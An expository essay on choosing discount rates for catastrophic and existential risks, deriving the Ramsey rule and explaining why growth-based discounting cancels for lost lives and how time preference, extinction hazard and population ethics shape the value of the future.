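# Choosing a discount rate for catastrophic and existential risks in a growing economy

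## The growth-based discount rate and where it comes from

Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than an equal one today, and less weight the further off it is. Governments use it to compare sums that fall in different years, such as the price of a flood barrier now and the damage it prevents in 2090. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the weight falls, and small differences in it have very large effects over long periods. *Choice of social discount rate* (Groth, 2014), a chapter of lecture notes on economic growth, gives the example of 1,000 inflation-corrected euros due in a hundred years. They are worth 368 euros today at a rate of 1%, and about 90 cents at 7%.

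Discounting is awkward to apply to catastrophes. A pandemic, a nuclear war or an accident with a powerful new technology may do its worst harm decades from now, while the precautions cost money today, so the discount rate largely determines how much precaution looks worthwhile. Most economists justify a positive rate at least partly by growth, on the grounds that people in the future will be richer and so will miss a given sum less. To judge whether this reason applies to a disaster, we need to see how growth enters the rate.

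### Discounting consumption and discounting welfare

The term "discount rate" has more than one meaning, which Groth blames for serious confusion even in academic debates. The consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which a small amount of extra consumption loses present value as it moves further into the future. Consumption here includes goods without a market price, such as clean air and safety, wherever economists can reasonably estimate their value (Greaves 2017, *Discounting for Public Policy*). Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which an appraisal gives less weight to welfare itself (economists usually say "utility") merely because it comes later.

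Frank Ramsey already distinguished the discount rate for money from the discount rate for utility in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Whatever he thinks about next year's happiness, someone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, because he can always swap one for the other. His discount rate for utility may be quite different, since an extra pound will mean more or less to him as his spending changes.

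A person with no time preference (ρ = 0) can therefore still discount money (r > 0). Suppose she cares as much about her life in twenty years as about her life today, and expects to be twice as rich by then. She would rather have an extra $100 now, when it buys something she would otherwise go without.

### From discounted welfare to the Ramsey rule

The standard derivation starts from a measure of total welfare, which adds up utility over all future time and discounts it at the rate ρ:

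W = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) dt, from t = 0 onwards,

where c_t is consumption per person at time t and u(c_t) is the utility that a person gets from it. Population is constant here to keep the formula short; Greaves and Groth both let it vary, and the result is the same.

The next ingredient is the shape of u. Extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, and the curvature of utility, η, measures how fast its value falls: by about η per cent for each 1% rise in consumption. If η is the same at every level of consumption, utility takes the form

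u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η), or log c when η = 1,

and the value of one more unit, the marginal utility, is c^(−η). With η = 1.5, a person who is twice as rich as another gets about 35% as much from an extra dollar.

Now compare a small unit of consumption at time t with the same unit today. The later unit adds e^(−ρt) c_t^(−η) to total welfare, and the earlier one adds c_0^(−η). Dividing the first amount by the second gives the present value of a unit at time t:

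R(t) = e^(−ρt) (c_t / c_0)^(−η).

If consumption per person grows at a constant rate g, then c_t / c_0 = e^(gt), and the expression becomes

R(t) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t).

The present value thus falls at the yearly rate

r = ρ + ηg.

This is the Ramsey rule. Its growth term, ηg, discounts future consumption because the recipients will be richer. In a shrinking economy, g and the growth term are both negative, because the recipients will be poorer than the people who pay.

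Gollier (2024), in *Discounting*, derives the growth term without calculus. Croesus consumes twice as much as John, and a policy would take one dollar from John to give several to Croesus. Gollier supposes that people who do not know which of the two they will be would accept the policy only if Croesus receives at least four dollars. In an economy that grows at 2% a year, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so the present generation is John and the generation 35 years ahead is Croesus. A dollar invested for that later generation should therefore grow to at least four, which requires a return of 4% a year. In the formula, this is the case ρ = 0, η = 2 and g = 2%. On this reading, the growth term reflects a dislike of inequality between generations, and an investment for richer descendants has to earn a higher return because the poorer generation pays for it.

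### The return on capital and the modified golden rule

Interest rates enter the derivation at this point because a society can invest a unit of output instead of consuming it. The net return on capital is the extra output this investment yields each year, net of depreciation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) sets out why this return and the Ramsey rate must coincide if a society saves the right amount. Suppose the return is higher than ρ + ηg. Then people could consume one unit less today, invest it, and soon afterwards enjoy extra consumption worth more than the unit they gave up, so their saving was too low. If the return is lower than ρ + ηg, they could raise welfare by consuming more now. Only when the two are equal does no small shift between dates help. Groth applies the same condition to an economy in which technical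 progress raises consumption at a steady rate g. In the long run its optimal path satisfies

net return on capital = ρ + ηg,

which economists call the modified golden rule.

The modified golden rule is named after Edmund Phelps's golden rule, which identifies the constant saving rate that gives every generation the highest consumption per person. HET Website's *Neoclassical Optimal Growth* shows that, without technical progress, this is the rate at which the return on capital equals population growth. Technical progress at the rate g adds g to the required return. Neither ρ nor η appears because Phelps's rule compares consumption in different steady states, ignoring both the utility people get from it and the consumption they would give up to move from one state to another. With a constant population, g = 2%, ρ = 0.5% and η = 1.5, the golden rule requires a return of 2%, and the modified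 rule requires 3.5%.

A higher required return means a smaller stock of capital, since the return falls as capital accumulates. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* states that optimal paths with discounting converge to the modified golden rule, which lies below the golden rule. An economy whose capital stays permanently above the golden-rule level is wasteful, because some other path would give at least as much consumption at every date and more at some.

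The modified golden rule joins two reasons for discounting that people often offer separately: future people will be richer, and money invested now earns a return, so a smaller sum today can pay for a larger loss later. On an optimal path, both reasons lead to the same rate. Off that path, the rates differ, and Greaves explains how to interpret the gap. Suppose capital returns 5%, the Ramsey rate is 3.5%, and a public project returns 4%. The project is better than consuming the money, because its return exceeds the Ramsey rate, but worse than investing the money in capital, which returns more. The gap between the Ramsey rate and the return on capital is a sign that society saves too little.

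The rule also doesn't specify whether growth determines the return on capital or the return determines growth. In Groth's model, technical progress fixes g, and the return on capital adjusts to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an economy in which the return is fixed and growth adjusts to g = (return − ρ) / η. With a return of 5%, ρ = 3% and η = 1, the optimal growth rate is 2%. In that economy, a technology that makes capital more productive raises both growth and the discount rate.

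### Ramsey, Cass and Koopmans

Ramsey did not write the formula that bears his name. He asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called discounting utility "ethically indefensible" and mostly answered the question without it. In the second part of his paper he did allow for discounting, and found that the marginal utility of consumption then falls at the rate r − ρ. When consumption grows at the rate g, marginal utility falls at the rate ηg, so equating the two rates gives r = ρ + ηg, a step Ramsey did not take. He did show that in an economy at rest, where nobody saves and everyone discounts utility at the same rate, the return on capital equals ρ, which is the modified golden rule with zero growth.

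In separate papers in 1965, the economists David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans combined Ramsey's welfare calculation with the growth model of Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, in which output depends on capital and a growing labour force. According to Spear and Young's *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth*, Cass published his paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, while Koopmans had prepared his for a study week at the Vatican in October 1963. Ramsey had excluded inventions except those that come with the accumulation of wealth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1967 paper by James Mirrlees was one of the first to add technical progress to Ramsey's model.

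Cherrier and Duarte, in *How the "Ramsey formula" came to define time discounting in economics (1950-2000)*, trace the formula through debates on public investment and the energy crisis. They conclude that it became established as a recipe for discount rates only in the 1990s, when economists discussed climate models for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and they say Kenneth Arrow was pivotal in spreading it. In their account, the formula also changed from a condition that an optimal path satisfies to a definition of the discount rate. An analyst who treats it as a definition can put in any forecast of g and get a rate without asking whether the economy is on an optimal path, or whether the derivation covers the thing being discounted.

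### A million dollars in a hundred years

If ρ = 0.5%, η = 1.5 and g = 2%, the Ramsey rule gives r = 0.5% + 1.5 × 2% = 3.5%. At that rate, a loss of $1 million in a hundred years is equivalent to a loss of about $30,000 today (e^(−3.5) × $1 million). Most of the reduction comes from growth, since time preference alone would leave the loss at about $607,000.

These inputs are close to what specialists choose. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, compare a survey of 197 economists with one of 29 philosophers. The economists' median ρ was 0.5%, and their mean η was 1.4. The resulting rate here is still on the high side of expert opinion. When asked directly for a long-term discount rate, the economists gave an average of 2.27%, about one percentage point below what the simple Ramsey rule implies from their own inputs.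 Some explained that they had adjusted for uncertainty, which the simple rule leaves out.

If a new technology permanently raises growth to 10% a year, and ρ and η stay the same, the discount rate becomes 0.5% + 1.5 × 10% = 15.5%, and the same million-dollar loss is worth about 19 cents.

| Growth per person (g) | Discount rate (r) | Consumption per person in 100 years, as a multiple of today's | Present value of a $1 million loss in 100 years |
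|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 1 | $607,000 |
| 2% | 3.5% | 7.4 | $30,000 |
| 10% | 15.5% | 22,000 | $0.19 |

For an ordinary sum of money, the last figure is more reasonable than it looks. If people consume 22,000 times as much as we do, a million dollars is the same share of their budget as $45 is of ours, and with η above 1 it matters less to them than $45 does to us. And if capital returned 15.5% a year for a century, anyone who invested 19 cents today could give them the million dollars.

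The 15.5% rate becomes a problem when the million dollars is part of the damage estimate for a catastrophe. An official who applied this rate would refuse to pay 20 cents now to prevent a million dollars of damage that was certain to occur in a century. The faster the economy was expected to grow, the less the official would pay, even if the technology driving the growth also created the danger. This raises the question of whether faster growth should make a future catastrophe matter so little.

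### Catastrophes, and the conditions of the formula

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of whole societies, such as a pandemic that kills tens of millions or a war that destroys much of the world's wealth. Most such disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild. The extreme case is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The extinction hazard, h, is the probability per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. The one-time extinction probability, p, is the chance that a single event or decision, such as adopting a technology, causes extinction.

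Appraisals measure such chances by the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing $1 million in a hundred years is an expected loss of $10,000 at that date, worth about $300 today at a discount rate of 3.5%. Multiplying by 1% accounts for the disaster being unlikely. The discount rate is then used separately to convert the future loss to a present value, and the Ramsey rule is valid for that purpose only under certain conditions.

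The loss must be marginal, meaning too small to change the value of an extra unit of consumption. Greaves presents the rule as a test for marginal projects. The derivation above compared small units of consumption and held marginal utility fixed at each date. A disaster that halved consumption would violate this condition, because at η = 1.5 it would make each remaining dollar about 2.8 times as valuable. Valuing the whole loss at the original marginal utility would therefore understate the harm.

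The growth path, meaning the whole future course of consumption per person, also has to be given. Groth restricts the rule to "minor" or "local" projects, meaning those that do not alter features of the whole economy such as its long-run growth rate. For large projects that do, he points out, neither g nor r is known in advance, so the analyst has to solve a broader problem starting from ρ and η. A technology that would raise growth from 2% to 10% is a large project in this sense, and the table above gives different discount rates for those two growth rates.

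Finally, the derivation assumes that there will always be people to consume. Its welfare sum runs for ever, and Greaves notes that the standard framework treats the number of people as given, regardless of policy. Ramsey explicitly assumed that his community lasts for ever and that "no misfortunes will occur to sweep away accumulations". Later in the paper, he named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor he had neglected. He did not think a very low interest rate could make up for the omission, because such events destroy principal as well as interest and may make the true return negative.

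## Decide what is lost: income, lives or the whole future

The Ramsey rule is used to value a small amount of future consumption. A catastrophe may reduce consumption, kill people or end humanity, and a forecast that people will be richer affects the value of each loss differently. An analyst therefore has to separate these losses before choosing how to discount them.

### Four kinds of loss

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Parfit distinguishes a lower standard of living in some future period from "grave harms" such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation. Analyzing catastrophes requires finer categories: small losses of income, collapses of income, deaths short of extinction, and extinction.

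In the ordinary case, a small loss of income such as a flooded warehouse, the growth term applies in full as long as g describes the people who bear the loss. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, gives an example where g does not describe them. Someone can give one unit of consumption to A in 50 years or to B in 100 years, and both will consume half as much as the giver does now. With η = 1, the unit is worth twice as much to either of them as to the giver, so the two gifts are equally good. To express this through discount rates, an analyst would need −1.4% a year for A and −0.7% for B, and compounding each rate over its period would only return the same factor of two. Where the victims will be poor, it is easier to compare their consumption with ours directly and leave time out of it.

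If a catastrophe makes income collapse, the growth forecast still matters because it shows how rich the victims would have been. But marginal utility rises as they lose more, so the analyst has to compare their total welfare before and after the loss. Méjean et al. note in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* that economists also model natural disasters and epidemics as a drop in consumption. This is convenient, but an epidemic kills people, and a model that counts the deaths only as lost consumption will discount them as if they were lost income.

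Deaths need separate treatment even when most of humanity survives, because the growth term drops out of their present value, as it does for each life-year lost to extinction. Unlike other mass deaths, extinction also prevents all future births, so the size of the loss depends on whether people who would never exist count.

| Loss at date t | What to enter for date t | Does growth reduce its present value? |
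|---|---|---|
| Small loss of income | The lost consumption | Yes, at the full rate ηg |
| Collapse of income | The whole fall in utility, converted into consumption | In part, because the victims start out richer but each further loss hurts more |
| Deaths that leave humanity going | The life-years lost, at their value on that date | No, only ρ remains |
| Extinction | All the life-years that count, at their value on each date | No, only ρ remains |

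### Why the growth term cancels

Comparing life with death requires a utility function with a meaningful zero. The function in the derivation of the Ramsey rule, c^(1−η)/(1−η), is negative at every level of consumption when η is above 1. That does no harm in a comparison of two incomes, but if being dead counts as zero, it makes every life worse than none. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, an economic analysis of whether faster growth from artificial intelligence is worth a risk of extinction, therefore adds a constant, ū:

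u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ū + log c when η = 1.

The constant does not affect marginal utility, written u′(c), so the Ramsey rule stays exactly as it was.

Suppose now that a disaster at date t takes away one year of somebody's life. Total welfare falls by

e^(−ρt) u(c_t).

An appraisal usually works in money, so the next step is to price the lost year in consumption at date t. One more unit of consumption at that date is worth u′(c_t) in utility, and the lost year is worth u(c_t). Its price is therefore

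u(c_t) / u′(c_t).

To bring this price back to the present, the analyst multiplies it by the discount factor behind the Ramsey rule:

e^(−ρt) u′(c_t) / u′(c_0).

Multiplying the price by this factor, which falls at the rate ρ + ηg, gives

[u(c_t) / u′(c_t)] × [e^(−ρt) u′(c_t) / u′(c_0)] = e^(−ρt) u(c_t) / u′(c_0).

The marginal utility at date t appears once in each bracket, on opposite sides of the division, so it cancels and only ρ still discounts the loss.

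The cancellation has a simple explanation. Growth makes a future dollar less valuable to its owner. For the same reason, it takes more future dollars to equal a year of life. The discount rate records the first effect and the price of a life-year records the second, and the two are the same size. Growth does remain in u(c_t), where it works the other way, since a year of a richer life contains somewhat more welfare. (The division by u′(c_0) assumes that people pay a small enough amount today to leave their own marginal utility unchanged.)

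### A year of life, fifty years from now

Economists often express the value of a life-year as a multiple of one year's consumption per person:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) c).

Jones estimates v for the United States from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. He uses about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or about $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6.

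With η = 2, and with today's consumption as the unit, a v of 6 requires ū = 7. The two functions are then

u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1.

The value of life rises faster than consumption. Doubling consumption can raise v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, from 6 to 13. Because consumption is then twice as high, each life-year is worth 26 years of today's consumption. A richer person gains less from an extra unit of consumption and so will give up more consumption to stay alive. Jones finds that how fast v rises depends heavily on η, since v grows only with the logarithm of consumption when η = 1, but with the square of consumption when η = 3.

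This illustration uses Jones's calibration but is not one of his findings. Suppose ρ = 0, so that growth is the only reason to discount, and consumption grows at 2% a year for 50 years. Consumption is then 2.72 times today's level, and v has risen to 18, so a year of life is worth 18 × 2.72 = 49 years of today's consumption. The discount rate is 0 + 2 × 2% = 4%, which reduces any amount in 50 years to 13.5% of its size, and 13.5% of 49 is 6.6. The shorter formula gives the same answer, 7 − 1/2.72 = 6.6. A life-year in 50 years is therefore worth 6.6 years of today's consumption, slightly more than the 6 that a life-year is worth today.

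Two common shortcuts give much lower figures. An analyst who takes today's value of 6 and discounts it at 4% gets 0.81, about an eighth of the correct value. A more careful analyst may let the value of life rise in proportion to income, so that v stays at 6 while consumption grows, and get 6 × 2.72 × 13.5% = 2.2, a third of the correct value. In this calibration, a 1% rise from today's income raises the price of a life-year by about 2.2% (the general expression is η + 1/v), so a value that rises only in proportion to income grows too slowly to offset the discounting.

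The next table repeats the calculation for other values of η, each time resetting ū so that v is 6 today, to check whether the result depends on the choice of η = 2. All amounts are in years of today's consumption.

| η | Discount rate | Today's value, discounted | Value rising with income, discounted | Correct present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.81 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
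| 3 | 6% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 6.4 |

The correct value hardly changes with η, while the shortcuts change by a factor of about seven. People who disagree about η can therefore still agree on what a future life-year is worth if they agree on what it is worth today. Letting the value rise with income is a fairly good approximation when η = 1 but a poor one when η is higher.

The calibration is less reliable for poor people. It sets utility to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that, and nobody should conclude that their lives are worth less than nothing. Jones also mentions an argument by the economist Sherwin Rosen that v should perhaps never fall below 1, because people would give up at least their consumption in order to have it. With this function, v falls below 1 when consumption is under about $11,400 a year. Growth from today's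 American average moves consumption further above the range where the calibration is unreliable, but a collapse would move it into that range.

### How the errors look in a spreadsheet

A typical appraisal has one row for each year, with columns for the expected life-years lost, the value of a life-year, and a discount factor. Here is the row for year 50, using $40,000 as today's consumption and $240,000 as today's value of a life-year.

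| Value of a life-year entered for year 50 | Discount rate | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| $240,000, the same as today | 4% | $32,000 |
| $652,000, rising with income | 4% | $88,000 |
| $1.96 million, from u(c)/u′(c) | 4% | $265,000 |
| $1.96 million, from u(c)/u′(c) | 0% | $1.96 million |

Only the third row is right. The mistake in the first is the easiest to spot, because the value column shows the same inflation-corrected number in every year. The second is harder to notice, because the column does rise and the analyst can point to the adjustment. A reviewer can test it by dividing each year's value by that year's consumption. If the answer is still 6 after decades of growth, the appraisal has kept v constant. In the last row, the analyst has set the rate to zero because growth should not discount lives, but has also let the value of life rise. This includes growth in the value of life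 but not in the discount rate, and overstates the loss more than sevenfold.

A rough method requires no forecast of v. The analyst keeps today's $240,000 in every row and discounts the lives at ρ alone. With ρ = 0, the present value is $240,000, about 10% too low. The spreadsheet needs separate columns for lives and money, because lost income is still discounted at the full 4%. If ρ is 0.5% instead of zero, discounting over the 50 years lowers both the exact and rough figures by 22%.

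### Money that earns a return

An official might accept the cancellation and still want to discount deaths because money invested today will grow. If capital returns 4%, $135,000 set aside now becomes $1 million in 50 years. If a flood then destroys $1 million worth of houses, the fund can pay for new ones, and the owners end up no worse off. Spending more than $135,000 today to prevent the flood would have been wasteful.

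This argument assumes that the victims can receive the money. A fund cannot pay people killed by a chemical leak. It can pay their families, but that compensates for the families' loss, not for the years the dead would have lived. After extinction, nobody is left to receive the money. The climate model in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2014) includes this limit by defining a collapse as an event after which welfare does not depend on anything people did before it, so they cannot invest to improve it.

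A better version of the argument would use the fund to save other people's lives. Suppose an agency invests $265,000 instead of spending it to prevent the loss of one life-year 50 years from now. At 4%, the money grows to $1.96 million, which is what one life-year will be worth to people by then, so the agency gains nothing by waiting. The calculation of the $265,000 already includes the return on capital, so that return is no reason to discount the deaths again.

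The agency would gain from waiting only if saving a life-year still cost $240,000 at that point, so that its fund could save eight. That might happen after a medical breakthrough, but it would be a strange general assumption, because a society that valued a life-year at nearly $2 million would already have paid to save those it could for $240,000. If the danger is extinction, the agency has to spend the money on prevention before the event, because there would be no later population to save.

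Parfit, in *An attack on the social discount rate*, grants that some opportunity costs increase over time but denies that this justifies discounting by time. Tarsney, borrowing a reply from Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, explains that the analyst can instead compare the available projects directly, including leaving the money in the market, and count any investment that taxes or regulation would displace. For a risk of extinction, the analyst gives the market investment its own rows in the spreadsheet, which show extra income only in the futures where people survive.

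### Whether to discount lives at all

Tarsney goes further and argues that economists should stop using a discount rate to assess climate policy. He says ηg correctly measures the effect of moving consumption between dates only if, among other things, growth is constant and the same everywhere, all people alive at one time consume equal amounts, relative prices stay stable, and policy does not change the size of the population. He thinks none of these conditions has come close to holding for any significant length of time.

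Every useful model has some unrealistic conditions, so these alone would not discredit the method. Tarsney's more serious objection is that the growth term fits only the least important losses. If climate change only reduced the supply of ordinary goods, it would be milder than expected, and a rich world would still have plenty of them. People fear climate change because of disease, displacement, ruined natural places, deaths and perhaps a final catastrophe, and growth does not make any of these matter less.

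He illustrates the point about deaths with a person who consumes $50,000 a year for 100 years and gets 100 units of well-being from each year, or 10,000 in total. If her yearly consumption falls to $40,000, her well-being falls to 90 units a year and her total to 9,000. If she keeps her $50,000 but dies at 80, the total falls to 8,000. Both changes cost her $1 million of consumption, but the early death reduces her well-being by twice as much because she loses whole years, including the spending she valued most, rather than only the least valuable part of her spending each year.

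As with lives, the marginal value of some environmental goods may stay the same or rise as people get richer, because these goods are fixed in supply and have no close substitute. Tarsney observes that growth can raise the price of a holiday on a tropical island but cannot add much tropical coastline.

The best reply is that an economist can agree with everything Tarsney says about deaths and still discount every row at 4%, by explicitly entering a value for a life-year that rises over time. The result for year 50 is the correct 6.6, because the rising value cancels the growth term. Rising prices for coastlines and wilderness can do the same for environmental goods. Tarsney expects a defence of this kind and objects that the growth term then needs to be "offset and gerrymandered so extensively" that it no longer simplifies anything.

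That objection seems too strong for deaths. The correction takes one formula in one column and lets an agency use the same discount rate for deaths, damaged buildings and the cost of the policy. Tarsney's argument refutes the common practice of combining a growth-based rate with a constant value of life, but not discounting with the right prices. The running example shows that the error in the common practice is large.

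Tarsney would keep several categories of cost separate, including ordinary consumption, environmental goods that are hard to replace, harms like disease that fall mostly on the worst off, loss of life, and the risk of a global catastrophe. He thinks economic figures add little to our understanding of the last two. His case is stronger for extinction, because even with a formula for valuing a life-year, somebody has to decide how many life-years to count, and a single total hides that decision. But a government choosing between flood defences and pandemic vaccines has to compare the categories, and if it doesn't do so explicitly, it will do so implicitly. It can report each category separately and still show the value it used to compare them.

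### People who would never exist

The number of life-years extinction would destroy depends on a question in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. One answer includes only the remaining years of people alive when the disaster happens. Another also includes the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

Suppose that the population is constant, that people have 40 years left on average, and that humanity would otherwise survive for another 1,000 years. Extinction tomorrow would cut short 40 life-years for each person now alive. If future people count too, the loss is 1,000 life-years per person now alive. With the utility function of the running example and ρ = 0, these losses are worth about 250 and 6,950 years of today's consumption per person. Counting future people therefore makes the loss more than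 27 times as large, and this factor increases with the length of the future. Tarsney cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a future civilisation might generate up to 10^54 life-years of experience. At that scale, even a tiny change in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any other goal.

People who count only lives cut short can say that never being born deprives nobody, because nobody exists to miss out. An uncomfortable consequence is that if everyone stopped having children, humanity would die out without any lives being cut short, and the appraisal would include no loss of life. Those who count future people avoid this result, but they have to accept that the absence of a happy person is a loss comparable to a death and can justify very large sacrifices by people alive now.

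Neither position amounts to a discount rate. If only lives cut short count, extinction in 200 years is about as bad as extinction in 100 years, because each would cut short the lives of a whole population. A stricter version counts only people who are alive today. Their number falls over time, and Tarsney concedes that a discount rate could very roughly imitate this for a while. But within 90 or 100 years almost all will have died, after which the stricter view gives no weight to anyone. A discount rate would give some weight to people in 100 years and much less to people in 200. Anyone who holds the stricter view can build the expected deaths of present people into the model, where others can see the assumption.

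Mejean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, suggest that the most relevant trade-off in climate policy may be between present consumption and the mere existence of future generations. They model climate and the economy with a risk of extinction, and evaluate policies using number-dampened utilitarianism, a family of rules that multiply average welfare by a function of the number of people. If the function is constant, only average welfare matters; if it is proportional to the number of people, the rule adds up everyone's welfare; and many functions in between give a compromise.

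Paris School of Economics' *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?* uses such a model to compare rising emissions with policies that limit warming to 3°C or 2°C. A strong preference for a larger population always led to more ambitious policy. When that preference was strongest, the 2°C limit was almost always the best choice, even if the risk of catastrophe was low. A stronger preference for redistribution between generations had a less regular effect, at first reducing the effort to limit emissions. This preference raises the discount rate on ordinary climate damage because later generations are richer, whereas the preference for a larger population affects how much value the model places on those generations existing at all.

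Some readers will find it unacceptable that people today could be required to sacrifice so much for future people. Tarsney sympathises, and accepts that a society may limit how much it sacrifices for the future. He wants the society to set that limit separately and openly, after people have seen the undiscounted costs and benefits, because the limit concerns how much sacrifice morality can require, which has nothing to do with time.

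### A tenth of humanity, or a tenth of a chance

Suppose one technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, while another is certain to kill 10% of the population. Jones's model treats the two as equivalent because each person faces a 10% chance of death either way. He remarks that many people feel they should not be equivalent. Giving weight to that feeling would lead to more caution about extinction than his results imply.

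Part of the disagreement comes from what happens to the population afterwards. If only lives cut short count, the technologies in the 1,000-year example do equal damage, because each has an expected loss of a tenth of 40 years, or 4 life-years per person. If future people count, the 10% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 100 life-years per person. The loss from the certain deaths is at most 4 if births restore the population within 40 years, but 100 if it stays a tenth smaller for the whole millennium. Jones's model has fixed birth and death rates, so a population that loses a tenth of its members stays a tenth smaller than it would otherwise have been. Anyone who counts future people and expects the population to recover has a strong reason to fear the chance of extinction more than the certain deaths, without any special attitude to risk.

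People also disagree about risk itself. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for spreading deaths more evenly across the possible outcomes while the expected number stays the same. It quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of three environmental problems. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last is certain to kill 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in every case. Sunstein would deal with the one-in-a-million problem first, because he thinks losing 200 million people is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

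An older example from the economist Thomas Schelling points the other way. A family of four must fly, and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they split up, but flying together makes it very unlikely that any of them will be left to grieve for the others. Society might therefore prefer some deaths to come together. Schelling's reasoning supports sharing risks within a family, but it is hard to extend to humanity, because extinction would leave nobody to carry on as well as nobody to mourn.

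Surveys offer little support for catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to make choices about risks to other people's lives. Thirteen showed a preference for the more catastrophic option, three showed catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed. In one study of the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the reverse. In another study, more than 70% of participants would rather reduce the frequency of accidents with one death than of accidents with 300 deaths, even though reducing the larger accidents would have saved more lives in expectation.

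These results are weak evidence about extinction. In most of the questions, fewer than 1,000 people are at risk, and in all of them somebody survives. The answers also change with the wording. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem of a disease that threatens 600 people, 72% chose the safe programme when the outcomes were worded as lives saved, and 78% chose the gamble when they were worded as deaths. Rheinberger and Treich also report that people become less sensitive to each additional death as the numbers rise, but a government has no reason to copy this pattern if it comes from a failure of imagination.

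Bommier and colleagues examine what follows if a government does dislike risk to total welfare. In the standard model, which they call additive, the planner is indifferent to risk in the discounted sum of utility. In their alternative, the planner has no time preference but is averse to risk in the sum, and so worries especially about an early collapse that leaves total welfare very low. They don't model a partial loss of population, but the same aversion would lead the planner to prefer a certain loss of a tenth of the population to a 10% chance of losing everyone.

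Both models can be set to produce the same interest rate when the yearly hazard h is constant and nobody can change it. They then describe almost the same economy and would be hard to tell apart using market data, but they imply very different values for reducing the hazard. With constant consumption, the planner who dislikes risk in the total will pay 1 + ρ/h times as much as the planner in the standard model, where ρ is the standard model's time preference. If ρ is 1.5% and h is 0.1%, the ratio is 16.

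In Bommier and colleagues' climate simulations, where the hazard h rises with atmospheric carbon, switching from the standard planner to the risk-averse one changed the best policy about as much as multiplying the hazard by 100. They do not claim that either model is right, and they acknowledge an ethical objection to the risk-averse planner, who may choose policies that lower individuals' expected welfare to reduce the risk to society as a whole.

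Lowering ρ from 1.5% to 0.1% almost closed the gap. Some of this follows from the method, because keeping the interest rates equal also meant reducing the alternative planner's aversion to risk. But most of the movement was in the standard planner's policy, which became much stricter on emissions. The higher rate of time preference had been reducing the value of everything that a collapse would destroy.

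## Set time preference and the chance of extinction

When a disaster kills people, the growth term cancels, and the discount rate depends on pure time preference, ρ, and the extinction hazard, h. Humanity's whole future is worth anything from a few decades to many centuries of present welfare, depending on which of the values defended by experts are used for ρ and h. ρ is a moral judgement about how much later welfare counts, while h is a forecast that may be wrong, and the policy being appraised may change the hazard.

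### Why a hazard acts like a discount rate

Suppose humanity faces the same hazard h every year. The probability that it survives to date t is then e^(−ht). With h = 0.1%, this is 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years. If every year of survival contains welfare u, the expected welfare of year t is e^(−ht) u, and time preference multiplies it by e^(−ρt). Adding up all future years gives

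∫ e^(−ρt) e^(−ht) u dt = u / (ρ + h).

The expected future is therefore worth 1/(ρ + h) years of present welfare. This assumes that welfare stays constant, which is a small simplification in the running example with η = 2. Welfare there is 6 today and can never rise above 7, so growth could add at most a sixth to the value of the future.

| | h = 0.01% | h = 0.1% | h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 10,000 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |
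| ρ = 0.5% | 196 years | 167 years | 67 years |
| ρ = 1% | 99 years | 91 years | 50 years |

With no time preference, a hazard ten times lower makes the future worth ten times as much. With ρ = 1%, lowering the hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% adds only eight discounted years, because most of the value that the extra safety would preserve is far enough away to be heavily discounted.

The discount rate for ordinary income should also include the extinction hazard, h, because projects such as flood barriers provide no benefits after extinction. The Ramsey rule then becomes r = ρ + h + ηg.

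### The case for ρ = 0

Economists and philosophers who set ρ at zero argue that when a person lives is no reason to give their life less weight. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, compare two lives that are identical except that one begins 35 years later. At ρ = 2%, the later life counts for half as much, which they regard as discrimination by date of birth. They trace this view through English writers including Ramsey, who blamed discounting on a weak imagination, and Roy Harrod, who called pure time preference "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

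Parfit asked whether anyone would accept a lower weight for people who live far away. If distance is no reason to care less about a death, it is hard to see why time should be. Uncertainty often increases with time, but Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen wanted analysts to discount for the uncertainty itself rather than for time, according to Mintz-Woo's *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019). Even low rates have extreme effects over long periods. At 1% a year, a million people living 1,500 years from now together count for about a third of one person alive today, according to the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*.

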